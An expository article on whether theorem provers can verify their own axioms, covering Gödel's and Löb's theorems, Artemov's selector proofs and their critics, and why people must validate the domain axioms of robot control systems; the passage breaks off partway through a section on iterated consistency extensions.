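# Can a theorem prover verify its own axioms, and should people certify the axioms of a robot's control system?

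## What does a theorem prover check, and what is an axiom?

A theorem prover is a computer program that finds or checks formal proofs. Mathematicians use provers to check results line by line, and engineers use them to show that a program never overruns its memory or that a control system keeps a machine away from people. Every such proof starts from axioms, which are statements a formal system accepts without deriving them from others. A prover can establish that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Whether the axioms are true and whether they suit the intended job are separate questions, but people easily confuse all three because they use the word "verified" for each.

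### Proofs as lists of formulas

A formal language is a set of symbols with a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas. A rule of inference allows a new formula to be derived from existing ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives β from α and "α → β" (if α, then β). LibreTexts' *Deductions*, a chapter of an open logic textbook, defines a proof as a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas in the list by a rule. A theorem is the last formula in such a list.

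The textbook's own example has a single symbol P, standing for some relation between two things, and modus ponens as its only rule:

1. P(u, v) (axiom)
2. P(u, v) → P(v, u) (axiom)
3. P(v, u) (from lines 1 and 2)
4. P(v, u) → P(u, u) (axiom)
5. P(u, u) (from lines 3 and 4)

A program can check the proof just by comparing strings, whatever P means. The comparison is so literal that P(v, v) has no proof in this system, even though the example's axioms also include "for every x, P(x, x)". No rule so far permits the step from "every x" to v, which a reader who thinks about the meaning makes without noticing. In a prover, the kernel does this comparing. It is a small program that checks every inference, and users have to trust it.

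### The one-line proof

Under this definition, an axiom is a one-line proof of itself, because the proof's only line is both an axiom and the statement to be proved. LORIA's *Axiomatic system*, teaching material from a French computer science laboratory, opens its definition of provability with the clause that every axiom is provable. So it can be correct to say that a prover verified a statement that somebody had just typed in as an axiom.

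Lean, a widely used prover, accepts axioms without checking whether they are true. An engineer can declare as an axiom that a certain robot always brakes at 4 m/s² or more, restate it as a theorem, and cite the axiom as the proof. The editor then shows the same blue check marks beside this theorem as it would beside a difficult piece of mathematics. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* declares a false statement as an axiom, proves from it that 2 = 5, and warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

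Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the theorems it relies on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, any entry beyond Lean's three standard axioms (and some technical markers) means that the theorem holds only relative to the soundness of the added axiom. However, the command doesn't list assumptions written into the theorem's statement. In a 2022 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of Lean users' discussions, Yakov Pechersky proved 3 = 4 from a theorem statement that assumed 1 = 2, and the command reported no axioms. Someone has to read the statement to find such an assumption.

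Pechersky's trick works for any axiom. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, say A₁ to Aₙ, to reach its theorem T. In ordinary first-order logic, one can always move those axioms into the statement and prove "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then T" from the laws of logic alone. Every theorem is conditional in this way, even when nobody writes out the "if". LibreTexts quotes a passage in which Bertrand Russell, aged eleven, encounters this dependence on axioms. He had heard that Euclid proved things and was disappointed that Euclid began with axioms. His brother defended them by saying, "If you don't accept them we cannot go on".

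### Logical, mathematical and domain axioms

What it would take to justify an axiom depends on its subject.

Logical axioms hold whatever the symbols stand for. One example is "If everything has a property, then this thing has it", which supplies the step missing from the example above. Mathematical axioms describe a structure such as the natural numbers. For example, zero is not the successor of any natural number, which nobody checks with an instrument. Domain axioms describe the physical world or the machine, such as the least deceleration a set of brakes will deliver. Instruments matter a great deal for checking domain axioms, because an axiom that is true now can later become false.

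Software engineers have a standard account of where domain axioms enter a proof. Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the requirement R, a condition people want to hold in the world, from the specification S, a condition on what the machine does at its own inputs and outputs. Between them stands E, a description of how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show

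E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R is derivable from what stands to its left. Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and once the motor is off the car coasts another 8 inches. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Suppose wear lets the car coast 12 inches. It now stops nearly 4 inches too high, and the controller has done exactly what its specification asks.

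Some statements in E are more certain than others. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's commentary on Jackson's work, separates domain properties, which hold because of natural law, from domain hypotheses, which may fail. "Handbrakes are never used below −50°" is a hypothesis. A third group is expectations about people, for example that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. A prover treats all three the same way, as formulas it may use.

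### Four things that "verifying an axiom" can mean

Somebody who asks whether an axiom has been verified may be asking any of these:

- Is it *derivable* from the other axioms?
- Is it *consistent* with them, so that no contradiction follows from the whole set?
- Is it *true* under the intended interpretation, that is, when the symbols stand for what their author meant?
- Is it *fit* for a stated purpose?

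A prover can show that an axiom is derivable from the others by producing a proof, but the axiom may be derivable only because the others contradict each other, since every formula follows from a contradiction. Paul Jackson, Schanda and Wallenburg (2013), in *Auditing User-Provided Axioms in Software Verification Conditions*, found such a case in industrial code while using the automatic prover Z3 to audit axioms that engineers had added by hand. For every x up to k − 1, where k is the largest representable number, one axiom required rounding x up to give at most x + 1, and another required it to give at least −k. With k = 100 and x = −102, the result would have to be both at most −101 and at least −100, which is impossible.

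Z3 found that clash but missed a very similar one between two axioms about rounding down. The second clash came to light only when Z3 "derived" another axiom, about rounding to the nearest whole number, from the rest. The record of formulas used in the proof showed that the conclusion played no part. The axiom was derivable because the set was inconsistent, and any statement can be derived from two contradictory axioms.

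The miss also shows that although finding a contradiction proves the axioms inconsistent, failing to find one may only mean that the search ended too early. Proving consistency from within the system isn't a general solution, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

A consistent set of axioms can still be false of the thing it is supposed to describe. In the five-line proof, u and v could be Ann and Ben, and P(x, y) could mean "x is at least as tall as y". If Ann and Ben are the same height, all the axioms are true, which shows that they are consistent. If Ann is taller, the axiom on line 2 is false, because it says "if Ann is at least as tall as Ben, then Ben is at least as tall as Ann". Line 3 is false too. A checker passes the proof in both cases. The last line, that Ann is at least as tall as herself,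 is true even when line 2 is false, so a true conclusion does not show that the axioms are true.

False axioms also occur in practice. Engineers wrote 107 axioms for the Tokeneer ID Station, a security system that the US National Security Agency commissioned as a research project. Forty of these were hints, meant to be plain truths of logic and arithmetic. Jackson and colleagues found that 37 of the hints were true and three were false, one because of a typing error. The statements about the program that the three false hints were meant to help prove were all valid anyway.

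An axiom can also be true but unfit for its purpose. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, which Jackson counts among the contributory causes of the accident there. The indicator followed the electric current in the magnet that worked the valve, so "The indicator shows the state of the current" was a true axiom about the panel. But it was the wrong axiom for the operators, who needed to know the position of the valve.

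Axioms that are all true together must be consistent, but an axiom can be fit for a purpose without being strictly true, so the four do not form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it. For example, the toolset in the rounding study treats floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, as if they were exact real numbers. That assumption is false but often good enough, depending on how much rounding error the application can tolerate, which can't be determined by inspecting the axiom alone.

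### A robot that stops in time, and then does not

Suppose a mobile robot drives straight towards an obstacle, and its designers adopt these domain axioms:

- At the moment it starts to react, the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.8 m from the obstacle.
- It takes 0.1 s to react, and its speed stays at 2 m/s during that time.
- It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more until it stands still.
- The obstacle does not move.

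During the reaction time, the robot travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 4/8 = 0.5 m, and harder braking shortens it. The robot therefore stops within 0.7 m, with at least 0.1 m to spare, so "no collision" is a theorem. A prover that has the mathematics of motion can check every step.

Now somebody mops the floor, and the wheels can brake at only 2 m/s². The robot still travels 0.2 m while reacting, but braking now takes 4/4 = 1.0 m, so it needs 1.2 m to stop and has only 0.8 m. Braking over the remaining 0.6 m reduces the square of its speed from 4 to 4 − 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.6, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.26 m/s.

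The third axiom is false, but the proof contains no mistake, and checking it again on the wet floor would give the same result. The proof established that if the axioms hold, there is no collision, and that conditional is still true after the crash. A search for contradictions would not have caught the false axiom, because it is consistent with the others. Nothing in arithmetic or mechanics rules out good brakes.

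Deriving the axiom would not have helped much either. On a simple model of friction, a robot that brakes with all its wheels can decelerate at 4 m/s² if the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor is at least about 0.41. The designers could take as their axiom that the coefficient is at least that high, and prove the braking figure as a theorem. The axiom about friction would still be false on the wet floor, and somebody would still have to measure the floor's friction.

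The size of the error matters too. Any deceleration above about 3.3 m/s² stops this robot within 0.8 m, so if the brakes manage only 3.5 m/s², the axiom is false but the robot still stops in time. The assumption about the obstacle leaves less room for error and is easier to forget to write down. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 0.6 m in the 0.6 s the robot takes to stop on a dry floor, but the spare margin was only 0.1 m.

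A false assumption about wheels on a wet surface killed people when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under load or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required load on both shock absorbers. The braking logic used these signals to judge whether the aircraft was on the ground.

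The right gear touched the runway 770 m from the threshold. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, and neither the spoilers nor the reversers worked until then. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning up, took about another four seconds. According to a separate engineering account from the University of Bielefeld, this happened because extra airspeed kept the wings lifting, so the tyres pressed only lightly on the flooded runway and slid over the water. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two people died. The braking logic was only one factor, since the crew landed about 20 knots fast with a tailwind, and three of the four main tyres were considerably worn. But the systems were designed to activate only under certain conditions, and the aircraft did not meet them even though it was on the ground.

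### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with each of its written requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. A formal proof is a form of verification. It shows that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions, but not whether the specification and assumptions were the right ones.

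Van Lamsweerde's running example, an automatic handbrake, shows that software can pass verification against a requirement and still leave a car unfit for use. One requirement is that the handbrake shall release when the engine speed is rising. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so software that meets this requirement will release the brake when a driver switches on the air conditioning in a parked car.

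Validation always depends on how a model will be used. The US defence department's rules for models and simulations, DoD (2024), define it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The next step is accreditation, the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, and the rules require a record of who made that decision. By this standard, the robot's braking axiom might be valid for a dry warehouse but not for a commercial kitchen, even though the proof is the same. Proofs about real robots need many more than four axioms, and a robot can test some of them itself while it runs.

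With these distinctions the two questions of the title can be put exactly.

1. *Can a theorem prover verify its own axioms?* Leaving aside the one-line proof that every axiom has, can a prover that reasons from a set of axioms show that those same axioms are consistent, true or fit for a purpose, without relying on some further assumption that is just as much in need of support?

2. *Should people certify the axioms of a robot's control system?* Given a proof that the robot is safe if its domain axioms hold, should an accountable person or body formally decide that the evidence for those axioms suffices for a stated use in a stated environment, and can people make that decision well enough for it to supply the assurance that the proof leaves out?

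## Can a formal system prove its own consistency?

Consistency looks like the property of axioms that a prover could best establish unaided, since it concerns only which strings of symbols can be derived. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert sought a proof, by elementary reasoning about finite strings, that no derivation from the axioms of mathematics as a whole ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove the usual formula for its own consistency. Logicians have since found several ways to avoid that formula, and in November 2026 one of these logicians, Sergei Artemov, argued that his way removes a barrier to self-verifying provers and AI.

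### What the theorem requires

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its formulas are about numbers, so it can express claims about proofs only if they are coded as numbers. Gödel assigned a distinct number to every formula and every finite list of formulas. "This list is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a computer can check. For a theory T, let □A abbreviate the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A from the axioms of T", and let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The usual consistency sentence, Con(T), is ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T.

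Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe a proof of the theorem that they checked line by line in Lean. Their version covers any arithmetical theory T that meets three conditions:

- A program can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom of T.
- T proves at least as much as IΣ₁, a fragment of PA. IΣ₁ has the basic laws of addition and multiplication, but it allows induction only for statements of the form "there is a number such that …", where a finite computation can check the rest.
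- T is consistent.

Such a T does not prove Con(T). It does not prove ¬Con(T) either, if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a number such that …". So if PA is consistent, Con(PA) is a true sentence that PA cannot prove.

The theorem limits only what T can prove about itself. Set theory, for example, easily proves Con(PA), but anyone who doubts PA has more reason to doubt set theory.

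### Löb's theorem, step by step

Gödel's result follows in one line from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The proof uses three properties of □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object and T has enough arithmetic to check it. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B once B is added by modus ponens, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 stated and proved within T.

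The other ingredient is diagonalisation. For any formula θ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence F such that T proves F ↔ θ(⌜F⌝), where ⌜F⌝ is the code number of F. So F is provably equivalent to a claim about its own code number.

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. To derive it, suppose that T proves □A → A, and use diagonalisation to get a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Then every line below is a theorem of T.

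1. L → (□L → A) (one half of the equivalence)
2. □(L → (□L → A)) (line 1 and D1)
3. □L → □(□L → A) (line 2 and D2)
4. □L → (□□L → □A) (line 3 and D2)
5. □L → □□L (D3)
6. □L → □A (lines 4 and 5)
7. □L → A (line 6 and the supposition)
8. L (line 7 and the other half of the equivalence)
9. □L (line 8 and D1)
10. A (lines 7 and 9)

Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which in classical logic is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ for A, T proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent.

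Löb's theorem covers more than consistency. The formula □A → A, which means "if T proves A, then A", is an instance of a reflection principle, a statement that what a theory proves is true. Even if T is sound, it proves □A → A only for sentences A that it already proves, where the instance adds nothing. So if T leaves a conjecture undecided, it cannot prove even that the conjecture is true if T proves it.

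### Truth has no formula

Soundness is the claim that everything T proves is true, and stating it in arithmetic requires a formula that defines truth. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula True(x) of arithmetic satisfies True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every arithmetical sentence A. If one did, diagonalisation applied to ¬True(x) would yield a sentence S equivalent to ¬True(⌜S⌝). But S would also be equivalent to True(⌜S⌝), which is a contradiction. Cheng's *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) compares this proof with Gödel's argument, which replaces truth in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") with provability.

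Arithmetic has partial truth definitions: for each n, a formula Trₙ defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, measured roughly by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate. PA proves that each Trₙ satisfies the usual truth conditions for the sentences it covers. No single formula defines truth for all arithmetic sentences, but any one proof contains only finitely many formulas, so some Trₙ covers them all.

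### What a self-proof would be worth

A theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Theories that don't meet those conditions can prove their own consistency and still be consistent. Even then, the proof is poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Finding such a proof is therefore at least as likely if the theory is inconsistent as if it is consistent, so the proof on its own cannot raise anyone's confidence in the theory's consistency.

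Hilbert's plan avoided this weakness because he wanted to justify strong systems by weak reasoning that nobody seriously doubted. A reader who trusted the weak reasoning would have learned something about the strong system. A self-proof could be informative in the same way if it used only a small, well-trusted part of the axioms, but the reader would then be relying on that part rather than on the whole system.

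### Changing the proof predicate, the arithmetic or the logic

The derivation above relied on an ordinary notion of proof, enough arithmetic to manipulate codes, and classical logic. Logicians have tried altering each of these.

It is easy to get a consistency proof by changing the definition of proof. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a deliberately silly example in which a sentence is provable* if it is provable and is not the sentence 0 = 1. Very weak theories can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable*. A subtler version comes from J. Barkley Rosser's work in the 1930s. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, explains that a number p codes a Rosser proof of a sentence if it codes a proof of the sentence and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. A consistent theory does prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser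 proof, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked in Lean. But Heck points out that even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with no induction, proves the "Rosser consistency" of many inconsistent theories. It can do this whenever the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1. Proving a theory's Rosser consistency therefore doesn't show that the theory is consistent.

Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. His self-verifying theories take subtraction and division as basic operations and express addition and multiplication only as relations, so "z is the product of x and y" means that z divided by y is x. Such a theory can prove that 56 is the product of 7 and 8, but it does not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

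That one omission blocks the argument for Gödel's theorem, as decimal codes illustrate. Writing 456 after 123 gives 123456, which is about 123 × 1000, so joining two strings produces a number roughly as large as the product of their codes. D2 requires T to prove that any two proofs can be joined into a third, but a theory that does not prove that products exist cannot prove that the joined proof has a code. Diagonalisation inside the theory fails in the same way, because it substitutes a formula's code into the formula itself, and the theory cannot prove in general that the result has a code. A logician working outside the theory can still build self-referring sentences about it, but cannot carry out the reasoning of lines 1 to 10 inside it.

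Willard uses that freedom to add an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. The theory can then prove its own consistency in one line, as it can any axiom. This would be only a trick without a separate argument, from ordinary arithmetic, that the resulting theory is consistent. A reader's assurance therefore rests on a stronger theory than the one whose consistency is in question.

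The exception is also narrow. Its main versions concern proofs by semantic tableaux, which break formulas into parts in search of a counterexample and do not use modus ponens. According to Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), two of these tableau exceptions fail if the theory assumes that any two whole numbers have a product, although one of them still holds with an idealised form of a computer's floating-point multiplication. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the assumption that any two numbers have a sum. Engineers and mathematicians routinely take it for granted that products exist, so few of them would want to work in a theory without that assumption.

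Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, keeps multiplication and changes the logic. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) describes a system in which a statement about every number is true when the system's own search finds a proof of the general pattern, and false when the search refutes the pattern for a particular number. Otherwise the statement has no truth value. Logics with such gaps are called paracomplete. Ford's system proves that sums and products always exist, and Ford established its consistency with the prover Isabelle/HOL, again from outside the system. The gaps also make it possible to avoid Tarski's limit on defining truth. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines a truth predicate for the system's whole language as a term of the system itself.

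Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, users of this arithmetic can't assume that either every number has a property or some number lacks it, and they can't always prove "if A then B" by supposing A and deriving B. A single sentence for consistency still requires an addition to the system. According to Artemov's description of Ford's November 2026 work on Gödel's theorems in this setting, Ford obtains that sentence by adding a new rule of inference, which makes the system strictly stronger.

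### Selector proofs

Artemov thinks the formula Con(PA) is too strong to represent what Hilbert meant by consistency. He does not change PA or classical logic.

The complaint depends on nonstandard models. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, but they are also true of larger structures that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements greater than all of these. In such a structure, "for every x" covers the extra elements too. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so Con(PA) is false in some structure of this kind, and some element there counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. That element must be one of the extra ones, and it corresponds to no proof that anybody could write down.

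Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence by an infinite list, the consistency schema C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) means "n is not the code of a PA-proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence on the list, because checking one number is a finite computation. But infinitely many separate proofs do not make a proof. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, asks for two finite things:

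- a *selector*, a computable function s that, given n, produces a PA-proof of C(n);
- a *verifier*, one ordinary PA-proof that s succeeds for every n.

He argues that mathematicians use such pairs all the time. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a recipe for the coefficients and prove, for each pair of polynomials, that the recipe yields the right answer. In PA, this is a method for producing proofs, together with a reason why the method always works.

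The selector for consistency works on a derivation D as follows.

1. Join all the formulas in D with "and". Call the result E, and choose n large enough for Trₙ to cover it.
2. Build a proof of E → Trₙ(⌜E⌝), which PA supplies for any sentence in the range of Trₙ.
3. Build a proof of E. This is easy, because D already proves each of its parts.
4. Conclude Trₙ(⌜E⌝), so all the formulas in D are true in the sense of Trₙ.
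5. Build a proof of ¬Trₙ(⌜0 = 1⌝).
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

All six steps are mechanical, and PA can prove that they succeed for every D. By Tarski's theorem, no single truth predicate works for all derivations, so the selector picks one for each derivation.

None of this conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA proves "for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". Getting from there to Con(PA), the statement that no x is a proof of 0 = 1, requires inferring for every x at once that what s(x) proves is true. That inference takes a reflection principle that PA lacks.

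Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, uses the selector to identify which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out, a question he credits to the logician Lev Beklemishev. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs its selector produces use one finite set of PA's axioms. PA proves the reflection principle for any finite part of itself, so a compact proof can be turned into an ordinary proof of the "for every x" sentence. Gödel's theorem rules out an ordinary proof of consistency, so it rules out a compact one too. It doesn't rule out Artemov's proof, because his selector needs induction for increasingly complex formulas as D grows, and no finite set of axioms is enough.

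Artemov himself describes a much simpler selector. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the computation that shows this. If so, it derives C(x) from that proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this selector always succeeds. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls it "gerrymandered". It meets the formal definition, but in his view it does not prove consistency, because if x did code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would offer a fake proof. To exclude it, he requires not only the formal object but also a "contentual" proof, meaning an informal argument that a mathematician can follow and accept. He adds that the traditional view needs the same kind of judgement, since preferring Con(PA) to Rosser's contrived alternative requires thinking about meaning.

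### What the mathematics settles

Nobody in the debate over selector proofs disputes the theorems. Two papers by other logicians show how far they reach.

Grobner proves that every theory with a computable list of axioms that includes elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, selector-proves its own consistency schema. The proof uses the selector that Artemov rejects. Grobner also traces the core of the phenomenon to Pavel Pudlák, who showed in 1986 that PA has fairly short proofs of the statements "no proof of a contradiction has length at most m". Grobner reads Gödel's theorem as separating two kinds of uniformity, since a theory can have a single algorithm that proves every instance and still not prove the single sentence that covers them all.

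*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) takes no side on what consistency means, but gives an exact criterion that helps in judging the dispute. A theory T selector-proves the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). The method therefore establishes relative consistency, meaning that W is consistent if T is. This can be useful, since PA can selector-prove the consistency of some theories stronger than itself. It cannot do so for PA + Con(PA), the theory obtained by adding Con(PA) as an axiom, because that theory would then prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

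If W is T itself, the criterion becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. Gadsby notes that the selectors from this criterion are of a kind Artemov does not accept as genuine. Even so, the criterion shows that the mere existence of a selector proof of a theory's own consistency gives no information about its axioms.

### Does PA prove its own consistency?

Artemov argues that a formal system can prove its own consistency. He has defended this view since 2019, when logicians debated his first paper about it on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics.

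Timothy Chow's objection in *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019) concerned the traditional argument's usually unstated assumption that any elementary proof of PA's consistency could be mimicked by a formal PA-proof of Con(PA). Artemov has to deny this and accept a schema of proofs in place of one proof. Chow found that position tenable but old, and thought it had never caught on because people hesitate to call an infinite family of proofs elementary. Artemov (2019) replied under the same heading that induction in PA is itself a schema with infinitely many instances, and nobody objects to it for that reason. He compared Con(PA) to a test for real roots of x² + 1 that accepts the imaginary number i, arguing that a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1 is no more a proof than i is a real number.

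That reply has some force against the claim that Con(PA) is the only way to express consistency, but it doesn't answer Heck's objection that the alternative is too easy to satisfy. Heck took the property "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1" and showed that IΣ₁ proves it of PA + "0 = 1", a theory with a contradiction as an axiom. This works because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including the statement about n, while if a theory is consistent, n is not a proof of 0 = 1, and the theory can verify that by computation. Artemov protested that this was a misunderstanding, since his paper had discussed that property only to reject it. Heck answered that Artemov's actual proof was just an informal proof of the same thing.

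Artemov's preferred selector has an intelligible idea behind it, which the gerrymandered one lacks, but it still works if D ends in 0 = 1. In that case E includes 0 = 1, and the selector can build the proof of E that step 3 requires because D supplies it. The remaining steps go through as before and produce a formally correct proof that 0 = 1 does not occur in D, even though it is D's last line. Artemov's 2024 paper extends the construction to any theory T that contains PA, and nothing in the mechanical steps depends on T being consistent. He acknowledges that the construction's value "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

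Artemov's proposed use of the result has the same difficulty. Suppose PA proves "for every x, F(x)", where a computation can check F for any given number. Artemov wants to conclude that F(n) is true for each n without any assumption from outside PA. He argues that if F(n) were false, PA would prove that too, by computation, and someone could then construct a specific derivation k of 0 = 1. He rules this out because the selector gives a PA proof that k is not a proof of 0 = 1. But the selector would give that PA proof even if k were a proof of 0 = 1. Getting from "PA proves that k is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "k is not a proof of 0 = 1" therefore requires trusting PA's proofs, which is the point at issue.

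Artemov's answer is what he calls explicit reflection. For any particular number m and sentence A, PA proves "if m is a proof of A, then A". If m is a proof of A, PA proves A. If it is not, PA proves that it is not, and the conditional follows. This is correct, but it works one number at a time and gives no reason to accept the axioms, because an inconsistent theory also proves all these conditionals. Artemov's work does help people who already accept PA, because they can establish the consistency of each derivation without adopting a new principle such as Con(PA).

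Anton Freund's objections, which Artemov quotes in full in a 2019 posting, *Provability of Consistency*, drew on Hilbert's programme. One is that Hilbert wanted to justify PA in a weaker theory, and Gödel's theorem is a definite obstacle to that however one reads the consistency sentence. For a weaker theory T, PA will typically prove Con(T), a statement about all numbers that T itself cannot prove, so T cannot justify all of PA's theorems about numbers. Artemov called the objections mathematically correct but "not quite relevant", since Hilbert framed his programme before anyone had coded proofs as numbers. In the 2026 paper he grants that proving the consistency of a strong theory in a weak one, such as set theory in PA, remains out of reach.

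That part of the programme would have given a doubter a reason to stop doubting. Artemov defends a different part, a theory certifying itself, and bases his claim about machines on it. He writes that formal systems face no intrinsic logical barrier to verifying "their actual derivations", and he counts this against the Lucas–Penrose argument that minds outdo machines. Taken literally, the claim about derivations is right, since a prover could carry a selector and a verifier, and an independent checker could confirm both.

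However, the certificate would be of little use to someone worried about the axioms, because a selector proof of consistency exists whether or not the theory is consistent. Grobner's theorem does not assume consistency, so if the two contradictory axioms about rounding up that Z3 caught in industrial code were added to elementary arithmetic, the resulting theory would still selector-prove its own consistency. Z3's search, though incomplete, could at least reveal a contradiction.

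### Consistent and false

A better argument that established a theory's consistency beyond doubt would be useful, for a reason Freund also gives. If a theory T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then every theorem of T of the form "for every x, F(x)" is true, provided that a computation can check F for any given number. If such a theorem were false, it would have a counterexample, and T could prove by computation that F fails for that number. This would contradict the theorem, so T would be inconsistent.

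A consistent theory can still have a false axiom. Assume that PA is consistent, and add to it the axiom ¬Con(PA), "some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". The new axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is consistent because, by Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA). Grobner shows that Artemov's schema does not help, since the theory stays consistent even with every sentence C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on added. It still implies that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, although it also implies, for each particular number, that the number does not code one.

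The enlarged theory also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA would also be a proof from the enlarged theory's axioms. That conclusion is false, just as the conclusion is false when an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency.

If PA is consistent, PA + ¬Con(PA) has a false axiom about numbers, which a logician can identify by reasoning. Reasoning alone cannot show that a domain axiom, such as the robot's braking figure, is false, and no theorem about provability, including Gödel's and Artemov's, gives any reason to believe such an axiom.

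## What happens when an axiom is added from outside, and what could justify it?

If a theory T cannot prove Con(T), anyone who believes Con(T) can add it as an axiom. Con(T) is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, and a system's designer may choose any sentences as axioms, as long as a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. The new theory, T + Con(T), proves Con(T) in one line. The designer is therefore free to decide which axioms the system uses, but that decision doesn't make them true. Adding Con(T) doesn't get around Gödel's theorem either, because T + Con(T) has its own consistency sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.

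### Adding consistency again and again

Repeatedly adding consistency statements to T produces a sequence of theories in which T₀ is T, T₁ is T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ is T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. Each theory after T₀ proves that the previous one is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Alan Turing studied this sequence in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, presents it as a principled way for someone who already endorses T to extend T. The sequence gives someone who doubts T no reason to trust it, because every later theory contains all of T, including any contradiction in it.

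The sequence can go wrong at the first step, because adding a consistency sentence to a consistent theory can make it inconsistent. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) starts the sequence from a theory that is more than consistent. The theory proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number such that …", where a finite computation can check whether a given number meets the condition. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose mistakenly wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that a consistent system stays consistent when one adds its consistency sentence. Feferman gave a counterexample in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). The theory F = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but adding F's consistency sentence makes it inconsistent.

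1. Every proof in PA is also a proof in F, so Con(F) implies Con(PA).
2. F + Con(F) therefore proves Con(PA).
3. F + Con(F) also proves ¬Con(PA), because that is an axiom of F.

So this theory is consistent, but adding the true statement that it is consistent makes it inconsistent. If the starting theory meets the stronger condition, T₁ does too, and the sequence can continue.

### What the infinite stages hide

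The theory that comes after all the finite stages combines their axioms. Logicians call it T_ω, where ω is the first ordinal number after 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next theory, T_ω₊₁, should be T_ω + Con(T_ω). But Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it must contain a formula that defines the axioms of T_ω. Many different formulas define the same axioms, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

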